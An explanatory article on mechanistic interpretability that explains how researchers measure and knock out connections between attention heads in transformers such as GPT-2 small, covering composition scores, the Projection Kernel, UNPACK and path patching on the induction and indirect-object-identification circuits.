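# Knockout experiments on the connections between attention heads in transformers

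## What is a connection between attention heads?

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Later heads use the output of earlier ones, so an ability of the model often depends on a chain of heads. In a knockout experiment, also called an ablation, researchers switch off a head, or only the route by which its output reaches one other head, and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Such experiments are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its outputs. Many use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers know its 144 heads unusually well.

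### The residual stream

The input to a transformer is a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, the vectors then go through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP processes each position separately, using 3,072 simple units called neurons.

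Heads and MLPs leave the vector they receive in place: they compute something from it and add the result to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes it out as a plain sum:

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ added at that position, where $c$ ranges over every component in the layers so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

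A connection, which the literature on circuits calls an edge, is the route by which one component's output enters one input of a later component through the residual stream. GPT-2 small stores no separate weights for the link between a head in layer 4 and a head in layer 5. The first head uses a matrix to produce the output it adds to the stream, and the second reads from the stream by multiplying it by matrices of its own. The product of the first head's matrix and one of the matrices the second head reads with gives the direct effect that the first can have on the second through that input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls such a product a virtual weight.

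A vector that a head adds in layer 0 is still part of the total in layer 11, unless some component in between adds its negative. (Elhage and colleagues saw signs that a few heads and neurons do this, which frees up room in the stream.) So every head can in principle directly affect every head in every later layer. Two heads in the same layer cannot affect each other, because both read the stream before either writes to it.

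Two heads do not necessarily interact. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and reads from subspaces that are just as narrow. If all the directions one head writes to are orthogonal to those another reads from, the product of their matrices is zero and the second head reads nothing from the first. The composition score, a number from 0 to 1, measures how well the two sets of directions match. Wang describes his map of these scores as a chart of "potential connectivity, not traffic", since even a high score shows only what the weights allow.

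### A head as two maps

A head has four weight matrices, each 768 by 64 in GPT-2 small. Suppose the head is working at position $i$. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the stream at $i$ into a query of 64 numbers. At each position $j$ up to and including $i$, $W_K$ turns the stream into a key and $W_V$ turns it into a value. The attention score for $j$ is the dot product of the query and the key at $j$, divided by the square root of 64. Softmax converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, and $W_O$ expands the average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at $i$.

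Queries, keys and values only ever appear inside products, so the four matrices collapse into two. With $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$, the attention score and the head's output become

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The QK matrix settles where the head looks, and the OV matrix settles what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues bring out how separate the two jobs are with a thought experiment. Run a model that has only attention layers and store all its attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because everything nonlinear was in the choice of where to look.

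### Keys, queries and values

Now take two heads, a writer in some layer and a reader in a later one. Let $w_i$ be what the writer added to the stream at position $i$, and let $\bar{x}_i$ be everything else there, so that $x_i = \bar{x}_i + w_i$. Wang substitutes this into the reader's attention score, which splits exactly into four products (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{64}$):

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j + w_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j + w_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j$$

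The product $\bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j$ does not involve the writer at all. In $\bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j$ the writer's output sits at a position the reader might look at, and it enters through the reader's keys. This is K-composition. In $w_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j$ it sits at the position where the reader is working and enters through the query, which is Q-composition. The last product has the writer on both sides. Wang proves that its normalised strength never exceeds the K-score or the Q-score of the same pair, and he therefore does not count it as a connection of its own. (Anyone who strips the writer out of the reader's keys removes this product too, along with the K-composition term.)

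V-composition comes from the same substitution in the part of the head that moves information:

$$W_{OV}\, x_j = W_{OV}\, \bar{x}_j + W_{OV}\, w_j$$

The term $W_{OV}\, w_j$ is the writer's output passed through the reader's values. The reader moves information that the writer has already moved once, so the pair behaves like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Two heads that each attend one token back would together move information two tokens, and they suggest this may be why they often find heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back. K- and Q-composition do not reduce to a combined head in this way, because they change where the reader attends, and that change affects the output only through a softmax.

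The split into four is exact only while the scale of the reader's input stays fixed. GPT-2 normalises the stream before every read by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and applying fixed weights. Every step except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole stream, including the writer's output, so removing the writer slightly changes the scale at which the reader receives everything else.

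GPT-2 small has 28,512 candidate connections between attention heads, a figure Wang also reaches. Its 12 layers form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each pair of layers contains 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads. That makes 9,504 pairs of heads, with three connections per pair because each reader has three inputs. Wang's total rises to about 630 million if every neuron and the input and output matrices also count as readers and writers.

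### The induction circuit

The best-known use of a connection is the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit raises the probability of "sat". It takes two heads in different layers:

1. At the first "sat", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about "cat" to the stream.
2. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer forms a query for "cat". The key at the first "sat" now contains "cat", thanks to the previous-token head, so the two match and the induction head attends to "sat".
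3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to, and the logit of "sat" goes up.

The link between the two heads is K-composition. Without it, the key at "sat" would describe only "sat", and the query for "cat" would not match it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but none in models with one. This is expected because a head in the first layer can read only the tokens and their positions.

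*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend back to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens are a good test because the model can't use ordinary knowledge of which words go together to predict them.

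*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another way that connected heads can do the same job, using Q-composition. At the second "cat", a duplicate-token head finds the first "cat" and records its position. The induction head then uses that position in its query to find the token after the first "cat". This requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has.

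Even the K-composition version often involves more than two heads. Elhage and colleagues first reported that a single previous-token head supplied all the significant composition in their two-layer model. They later found a bug in the software behind this result, and the corrected results showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words as units of meaning rather than copying token by token. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

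### Indirect object identification

The induction circuit needs only one type of connection. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies a richer case in GPT-2 small, a grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to note all the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

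Their measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. (In a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".)

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. The main route starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads get the same information indirectly, through the token after the first "John". At the final word "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) read this information and pass it to the name-mover heads, which attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and copy the name they attend to into the output. All three types of composition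 occur along the way. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

| Writer | Reader | Input of the reader | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | Keys | Which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 and induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Values | Where "John" first occurred |
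| S-inhibition heads | Name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Queries | A signal to avoid "John" |

The other 13 heads are three weaker duplicate-token and induction heads, two "negative" name movers that make the right answer less likely, and eight backup name movers that take over when the regular ones are knocked out.

The S-inhibition heads mostly send a name's position rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered sentences. With the right name but the wrong position, the logit difference dropped from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model on average preferred "John". With the right position and a random name, it dropped only to 2.45. The circuit covers only the attention heads. The researchers left the MLPs untouched, though they found that the model cannot do the task when all MLPs after the first are removed.

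### Removing a head and removing a connection

Removing the previous-token head 4.11 takes its output out of the sum for everything downstream. This affects 84 heads in layers 5 to 11 through three inputs each, or 252 connections, as well as the MLPs from layer 4 onwards and the unembedding. Removing only the connection from 4.11 to the keys of head 5.5 changes one of those 252. Head 5.5 then computes its keys from $\bar{x}$, while its queries, its values and every other component still receive the full stream. Some experiments instead delete a direction of the stream itself, which removes whatever any component wrote along that direction for every component that reads the stream.

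The effect of removing a head is easy to mistake for the effect of cutting one of its connections. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the removal of eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. On an artificial induction test, the share of cases in which the right token ranked first fell from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched random set of heads left it at 4.40%. This fits the K-composition account well, but the removal also cut every other connection those heads had, so it cannot show that they acted through the induction heads' keys. The scores were also low to begin with, and in another model, OLMoE, removing random heads lowered the score from 4.80% to 1.30%, compared with 0.30% for removing previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues tested the route more directly by altering only what reached the induction heads' keys. They found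 that two heads, labelled 2.2 and 4.11, had a sizeable effect. The same test on the queries found no significant effect.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the distinction a formal shape. They treat the model as a graph in which an edge has three parts: a writer, a reader and the particular input of the reader that the writer feeds. To knock out an edge, they put some other value in place of the writer's output at that one input. They define the importance of any part $a$ of a model as the gap in performance that its removal opens up:

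$$I_a = P_{\text{without } a} - P_{\text{intact}}$$

Here $I_a$ is the importance of the part, and $P$ is the model's score with or without that part, on a measure where higher is worse. The usual measure is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens gives about 10.8. Li and Janson instead compare the damaged model's predictions with the intact model's, even where the intact model was wrong, which makes sense if the aim is to explain the model as it is.

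To measure induction, researchers compare the model's losses at different points in one text. Wang feeds the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and defines the induction gain as the average loss on the original minus the average loss on the copy. Olsson and colleagues use a broader measure on ordinary text, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, which captures how much the model benefits from a longer context of any kind.

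Whether a connection appears important can depend on the measure used. A knockout that lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount doesn't change the logit difference, but the loss rises because other words become more likely relative to both names. A figure for a connection's importance therefore means little unless the task and measure are specified.

Low importance is also ambiguous. If removing a connection on its own has no effect, the connection may be idle, or something else may be able to do its work. Wang and colleagues illustrate this redundancy with an imagined model that has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. The model fails only if both are removed. They also found redundancy in practice. When they knocked out all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, as backup heads took over.

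## How is the strength of a connection measured?

Whether a connection counts as weak depends on the measure of strength. Some measures use only the model's weights and give each connection one number for all texts. Others use the vectors that the heads write while the model processes a particular text. Even two measures of the same kind can differ on which connections are strongest, although they rank the rest in much the same order.

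### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to find out which heads of a two-layer model feed which. If the writer writes with a matrix $W$ and the reader reads with a matrix $R$, the score is the size of the virtual weight $RW$ divided by the sizes of its two factors:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

The size of a matrix here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. $W$ is always the writer's OV matrix. $R$ is the reader's QK matrix for K-composition, the transpose of that matrix for Q-composition, and the reader's OV matrix for V-composition. Wang calls the same quantity the coupling coefficient and extends it to neurons and to the input and output matrices.

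The division removes overall scale, so doubling every weight of a head leaves its scores unchanged. What is left is how well the directions match. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a set of perpendicular input directions, each with a gain (the singular value) and an output direction. A head's matrices have at most 64 of these in GPT-2 small. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared gain that falls on its $k$-th input direction, let $q_\ell$ be the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and let $\theta_{k\ell}$ be the angle between the two. Wang proves that

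$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

The shares on each side add up to 1, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is zero if every direction the reader reads from is perpendicular to every direction the writer writes to. It reaches 1 only if each matrix has a single direction and the two coincide.

Neurons are the easiest case, because a neuron reads from one direction and writes to one direction (its matrices have rank one). If the writer's direction and the reader's direction are 60 degrees apart, the score is the cosine of 60 degrees, 0.5. Wang finds that only 2,066 of the 623 million eligible pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small score at least 0.5.

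Heads spread their gain over many directions, which lowers their scores. Suppose a writer and a reader use exactly the same $r$ directions with equal gain on each. Each writer direction coincides with one reader direction and is perpendicular to the others, so the average squared cosine is $1/r$ and the score is $1/\sqrt{r}$. The score is therefore 0.5 with four shared directions and only 0.125 with 64, even though the two subspaces are identical in both cases.

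For randomly chosen directions, the expected $C^2$ is $1/d$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions, whatever the gains are. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, this corresponds to a score of about 0.036. The squared cosines between a unit vector and 768 perpendicular axes always sum to 1, so each one averages 1/768 for a random direction, and a weighted average of them has the same expected value. Elhage and colleagues had estimated the chance level by scoring random matrices of the same shapes, and they subtracted it by default. They remarked that most of their pairs of heads scored far below random matrices, but the remark accompanied the figure that their software bug had corrupted.

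Computing the score for a whole model looks expensive, since each connection needs the product of two 768 by 768 matrices. Wang avoids this by rearranging the norm. For K-composition,

$$\|W_{QK}W_{OV}\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(X^\top\, W_Q^\top W_Q\; X\; W_V^\top W_V\right), \qquad X = W_K^\top W_O$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the reader and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the writer. Every matrix inside the trace is only 64 by 64. One consumer graphics card scores all 28,512 connections between the heads of GPT-2 small in about a tenth of a second.

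### A census of seven models

Wang scored every pair of an earlier and a later head in seven open models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia). To judge whether a score is unusual, he needed to know how widely scores scatter by chance. Suppose a random rotation turns the writer's output directions while all the gains stay as they are. The variance of $C^2$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

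The scatter is widest when each side has a single direction and shrinks as the gains spread out. Wang converts each $C^2$ into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below $1/d$. The table gives the percentage of head pairs with a z-score of 2 or more, then the percentage with −2 or less.

| Model | Candidate connections | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
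| GPT-2 small | 28,512 | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 211,968 | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 756,000 | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 28,512 | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia 160M | 28,512 | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,523,712 | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,523,712 | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In a model with random weights, 2% to 3% of pairs lie beyond each limit. In the trained models, between 70% and 89% of pairs lie beyond one of the limits, averaged over the three types of composition. Wang calls pairs well below chance "avoidant", because their write and read directions are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. For K- and Q-composition, more pairs are above chance than below it in every model, though only barely for K-composition in GPT-Neo. For V-composition, more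 pairs are below chance in all seven models, and Wang does not settle why. This is consistent with an earlier test by Elhage and colleagues, who removed every V-composition path in their two-layer model at once and found only a small effect on the loss.

The pattern also varies with depth. In GPT-2 small, with the three types pooled, layer 0 heads tend to connect more weakly than chance to heads in layers 1 to 7, but strongly to those in layers 10 and 11. Connections stronger than chance are most common when the writer is in layers 2 to 6 and the reader is at most three layers later. Connections among heads in layers 7 to 11 are mostly weaker than chance. The S-inhibition and name-mover heads of the IOI circuit are all in those late layers, so a task can still depend on particular connections between layers that are weakly connected overall.

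A pair of heads can have a large z-score even when its overlap is close to chance. Wang plots the chance distribution for one pair in GPT-2 small, writer 4.7 and reader 8.10. The trained pair has a z-score of 15.7, and perfectly perpendicular subspaces, whose $C^2$ is zero, would have a z-score of −36. The pair's actual $C^2$ must therefore be about 1.44 times the chance value, which makes the score $C$, its square root, roughly 0.043 against 0.036 for chance. The median z-score among the avoidant pairs for K-composition in GPT-2 small is −8, which would correspond to a score of about 0.032 if the scatter were the same. Most of these departures from chance are therefore statistically clear but modest in size, and a typical avoidant pair still overlaps nearly as much as a random one.

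Almost half of the pairs in GPT-2 small score significantly above chance, so beating chance is a poor test of a strong connection. Wang therefore compares each connection with others that have the same type of composition and the same number of layers between writer and reader. He subtracts the group's median from each score and divides the result by a measure of spread based on the median absolute deviation. He doesn't use the ordinary standard deviation because the strongest connections inflate it by up to a factor of five, and using it would discard 61% of the selection. He then sets the threshold so that, by his estimate, no more than 5% of the selected connections are false positives. In GPT-2 small this leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 connections, or 3.7%.

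The selection recovers a known circuit, since the previous-token head 4.11 is the top K-composition writer into each of the five heads that behave most like induction heads. It also includes many long-range connections. Wang finds a selected connection in 6.4% of the pairs of heads one layer apart and in 12.5% of those eleven layers apart. But a connection counts as strong only relative to others of its type and length, with a separate median for each distance, so a selected connection across eleven layers can have a lower composition score than an unselected one between adjacent layers.

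Wang used published snapshots of the Pythia models from different points in training to find out when the pattern appears. Pythia 160M starts at chance. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of its pairs for K-composition and 73% for Q-composition are above chance, and none are below. The share below chance reaches 17% for K-composition and 8% for Q-composition by step 4,000, and 27% and 16% in the finished model, after 143,000 steps. Wang concludes that models learn to couple heads first and to keep them apart later. V-composition fits this order less well. In Pythia 160M, 7% of pairs for V-composition are already below chance at step 1,000, and 45% are by step 4,000. In Pythia 2.8B, 56% are above chance and none below at step 1,000, but 27% are above and 50% below in the finished model, so many pairs must have lost a coupling they had early on.

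### The Projection Kernel

The gains, or singular values, are the most disputed part of the composition score. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few directions with large gains can dominate the score. For example, a reader may have 90% of its squared gain on one input direction, and a writer 90% on one output direction. If these directions coincide, the score is at least 0.9, even if the other 63 directions on each side have nothing in common.

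Their alternative ignores the gains and compares only the subspaces. It uses the principal angles between them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the 64th. The Projection Kernel is the sum of the squared cosines:

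$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2$$

Here the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The result lies between 0 and 64. If the subspaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals the number of shared directions. Random subspaces in GPT-2 small would average 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The imagined pair that shares one dominant direction would score 1, far below chance.

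If each head's matrix is replaced with a projection onto its subspace, which sets all the gains to 1, the composition score becomes the square root of the Projection Kernel, divided by 64. The composition score for K-composition uses all of the reader's QK matrix and the writer's OV matrix, while the Projection Kernel uses only the two matrices that meet in the residual stream, the reader's $W_K$ and the writer's $W_O$.

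Yamagiwa and colleagues find that ranking all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by composition score and by Projection Kernel gives largely similar results. The rank correlation is 0.89 for Q-composition, 0.84 for K-composition and 0.87 for V-composition. Among pairs in the top 3% by at least one of the measures, the correlations fall to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Some of this drop comes from the selection itself, because a pair selected by only one measure necessarily ranks lower on the other. Still, many of the pairs in the top 3% by composition score alone have small Projection Kernel scores, so a list of the strongest connections depends a good deal on the measure used.

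Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the Projection Kernel and the composition score against heads with known functions. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, mostly following the IOI study, and checked how high the labelled heads appeared in each ranking. Their statistic, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be roughly 0.25 for a random one. Averaged over the three types of composition, the Projection Kernel scored 0.40 and the composition score 0.27. A simplified composition score, which keeps the gains but uses only the two matrices that meet in the stream, scored 0.30. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from dropping the gains. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, the composition score, the simplified version and the Projection Kernel scored 0.14, 0.22 and 0.27, and in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct they scored 0.19, 0.22 and 0.25. For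 V-composition in GPT-2 small, however, two general-purpose similarity measures scored 0.41 and 0.43, higher than the Projection Kernel's 0.29.

This evidence is useful, but it comes from one task. A strong connection between two heads unrelated to IOI counts as an error in this test, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships missing from the IOI labels.

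Wang keeps the gains on purpose, because the gain on a key direction in the QK matrix reflects how strongly the reading head's queries can match it. If no query matches a direction, information written there can't affect the head's attention. The composition score gives such a direction no weight, while the Projection Kernel counts it in full. This seems to make the composition score better for predicting knockouts, since removing a signal from a direction with almost no gain should change almost nothing. However, a large gain matters only if the model uses the direction, which weakens this argument.

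Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that the composition score depends on how one writes the weights down. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between $R$ and $W$ leaves their product unchanged but alters the norms in the denominator. This applies to the Projection Kernel too, because stretching a space changes the angles between the subspaces in it. (Both measures stay the same under rotations.)

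Preprocessing raises a more practical version of the problem. Researchers often fold the fixed weights of GPT-2's normalisation into the reading matrices. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but Yamagiwa and colleagues report that it changes composition scores substantially. Wang folds the weights in, which is the natural choice if $R$ is meant to describe what the reader takes from the stream itself. The main comparison by Yamagiwa and colleagues ignores normalisation, so the composition scores they criticise differ from Wang's. Folding can also affect the Projection Kernel, since it tilts the subspace a head reads from.

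Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value matrices. For any given writer, the Projection Kernel then gives every head in a group the same K-score and the same V-score. Composition scores can still differ between these heads, because each has its own query and output matrices.

### What the weights permit and what a head sends

A composition score measures how much would reach the reader if the writer's input were random noise spread evenly over all 768 directions. This is because the expected squared length of $Mu$ is exactly $\|M\|_F^2$ when the entries of the vector $u$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. Such an input is unrealistic, since the variance in real residual streams is far from evenly spread. In GPT-Neo, Wang notes, 43% of it lies in a single dimension.

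A strong connection in the weights does not imply a strong signal, because the earlier head may rarely receive input that it would write in the directions the later head reads. With K-composition, the later head's query must also match what the earlier head has added to the key, and that query depends on the text.

Head 4.7 of GPT-2 small is a hub by the Projection Kernel, with large overlaps with many earlier and later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it mostly attends to its own position, so it could be passing information on to later layers. But the residual stream also carries that information forward, and we can't tell from the weights how much the head adds.

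A weak score does not rule out a strong signal. Suppose a writer and a reader each have 64 directions with equal gain, and they share one direction while the rest are perpendicular. The composition score is 1/64, or about 0.016, less than half the chance level. The Projection Kernel is 1, against a chance level of 5.3. Both measures class the pair as avoidant, yet the reader picks up whatever the writer puts on the shared direction. Wang cites work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that specific pairs of distant heads communicate over channels with very few dimensions. An average over all directions can easily miss such a channel.

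To measure what a head sends, researchers have to run the model. Ferrando and Voita's Information Flow Routes, for instance, scores each component by how close its output is to the sum that includes it. Franco and Crovella trace signals between heads using a single run. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) propose UNPACK, which also needs only one run and no knockouts, gradients or training.

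UNPACK relies on the stream being a sum. The attention score that a reader at position $i$ gives to position $j$ splits into one part for each component $c$ that wrote to the stream at $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_c s_{ij}^{(c)}, \qquad s_{ij}^{(c)} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,\Delta_c(j)}{\sqrt{64}}$$

The strength of the connection from $c$ to the reader's keys is the standard deviation of $s_{ij}^{(c)}$ over the positions $j$. The measure uses the spread because adding the same constant to every score does not change the attention weights. A head that adds 2 to the score of every position therefore has a strength of zero, while a head that adds 3 to a single position moves attention there. The query $x_i$ comes from the actual text, so even a large key gets a low score if it matches no query. For a connection into an MLP, Chen and colleagues use the length of the vector that the component contributes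 to the neurons' inputs. In both cases they fix the normalisation scale at its value for the given text.

They compared these strengths with the effects of knockouts in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component (a head, an MLP or the embedding), they summed the strengths of its connections to all later heads over 1,000 sentences. They then subtracted the component's output from the input of every later attention layer and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. They repeated the test with later MLPs in place of later attention layers. Within a layer, the rank correlation between summed strength and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for the attention test, depending on the model, and 0.86 to 0.96 for the MLP test.

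These correlations are high, but Chen and colleagues tested about five components per layer and chose them to cover the full range of strengths, which makes a clear ordering easier to find than in a random sample. Each knockout also cut a component off from all later attention layers or all later MLPs. The test therefore supports the total of a component's strengths as a measure, but it doesn't show whether the score for one connection predicts the effect of cutting that connection alone.

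Chen and colleagues instead checked individual connections on the IOI task, using UNPACK to work backwards from a chosen reader. UNPACK divides the credit for the reader's output among the positions the reader attended to, according to what each one supplied. It then splits each position's credit equally among the reader's queries, keys and values, and divides each third among the components that wrote that input, in proportion to their contributions. Contributions can be negative, and when positive and negative ones nearly cancel, the proportions become very large, so the method sets a lower limit on the total it divides by. The equal split is a convention, but it does not affect the order of the writers within one input, which is what the comparison with the known circuit uses.

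The table shows how high the expected writers rank among all earlier heads that feed the given input, as a median over 100 prompts.

| Reader | Input | Expected writer | Rank without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads | Queries | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 3 |
| Name-mover heads | Keys | None (S-inhibition heads for comparison) | 10 | 21 |
| S-inhibition heads | Values | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 1 |
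| S-inhibition heads | Values | Induction heads | 2 | 5 |
| Induction heads | Keys | Previous-token heads | 3 | 7 |

When layer 0 is excluded, UNPACK ranks the known circuit's writer heads at or near the top and separates the query route into the name movers from the key route. Layer 0 heads receive a lot of credit almost everywhere, and Chen and colleagues suspected that they contribute to every prompt in much the same way, as a constant term would.

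Chen and colleagues ran the same sentences with three different names, so that the model had no duplicate name to detect. Duplicate-token head 3.0's share of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads dropped from 4.4% to 0.2%. Head 0.1 is also labeled a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit, but its share rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. A component can thus send a large signal that has little to do with the task. They therefore distinguish a component's contribution, which UNPACK measures, from its causal effect, which requires an intervention to measure.

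The comparison needs a control prompt that removes the task and little else. Chen and colleagues had no such prompt for their other test case, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier knockout experiments had identified six heads that the MLP in layer 8 relies on for this task. Among the 60 components outside layer 0 that feed this MLP, UNPACK ranked one of the six, head 5.5, second and another, head 8.8, only 31st.

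## How do researchers cut one connection and leave the rest?

Because a connection between two heads has no weights of its own to delete, researchers cut it while the model is running, by giving one input of one reader an altered copy of the residual stream:

1. Run the model on a text, and store the output of every component and the final logits.
2. Run it again on the same text. At the reader's layer, make a copy of the stream.
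3. In the copy, subtract the writer's output at every position and add a replacement value.
4. Compute the reader's keys from the copy, and its queries and values from the real stream. (To cut a Q- or V-connection, use the copy for the queries or the values instead.)
5. Run the remaining layers as usual and compare the logits with the stored ones.

### A cut in small numbers

Suppose the stream has two numbers at each position instead of 768. An induction head at the second "cat" computes attention scores for the first "cat" and the "sat" after it. This example leaves out other positions, the normalisation and the division by $\sqrt{64}$. Suppose multiplying the head's query by its key matrix gives the vector (1, 2). The attention score of a position is then the first number in its stream plus twice the second.

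The writer is a previous-token head. It writes (1, −0.5) at the first "cat" and (0, 1) at "sat". Everything else adds up to (1, 0) at both positions, so the full stream is (2, −0.5) at "cat" and (1, 1) at "sat". The scores are 1 and 3, which softmax turns into attention weights of 12% and 88%. The table shows how the scores change when the writer's output is replaced in the keys.

| Replacement in the keys | Score of "cat" | Score of "sat" | Attention to "sat" |
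|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 1 | 3 | 88% |
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The same vector, (0.2, 0.2), at both positions | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| The writer's output on another text: (0, 1) at "cat", (1, −0.5) at "sat" | 3 | 1 | 12% |

The stream at "sat" is still (1, 1), and the induction head computes its values from that vector, as does every other component that reads the stream there. A second head whose query gives the vector (2, 1) scores the two positions 3.5 and 3, the same as before the cut. But the induction head's own output changes, and this can change the outputs of later components that read it.

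Replacing a K-connection with zero has the same effect as replacing it with a constant vector, as long as the vector is the same at every position. The constant adds the same amount to every score for a given query, which doesn't change the softmax output. The choice of replacement matters more for queries and values. In the queries, a constant is multiplied by a different key at each position, so it can change where the head attends. In the values, it adds a fixed vector to the head's output.

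### Path patching

Wang and colleagues developed a version of this procedure, path patching, to trace the IOI circuit. The replacement comes from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. The method takes four runs. The first two store the model's outputs on the original and altered sentences. The third uses the original sentence but replaces the writer's output with the one from the altered sentence, while every other head keeps its original output. This gives the query, key or value that the reader would compute if only the writer had changed. The fourth run uses the original sentence again, inserts that vector at the reader and recomputes everything after it. The connection's importance is the average change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

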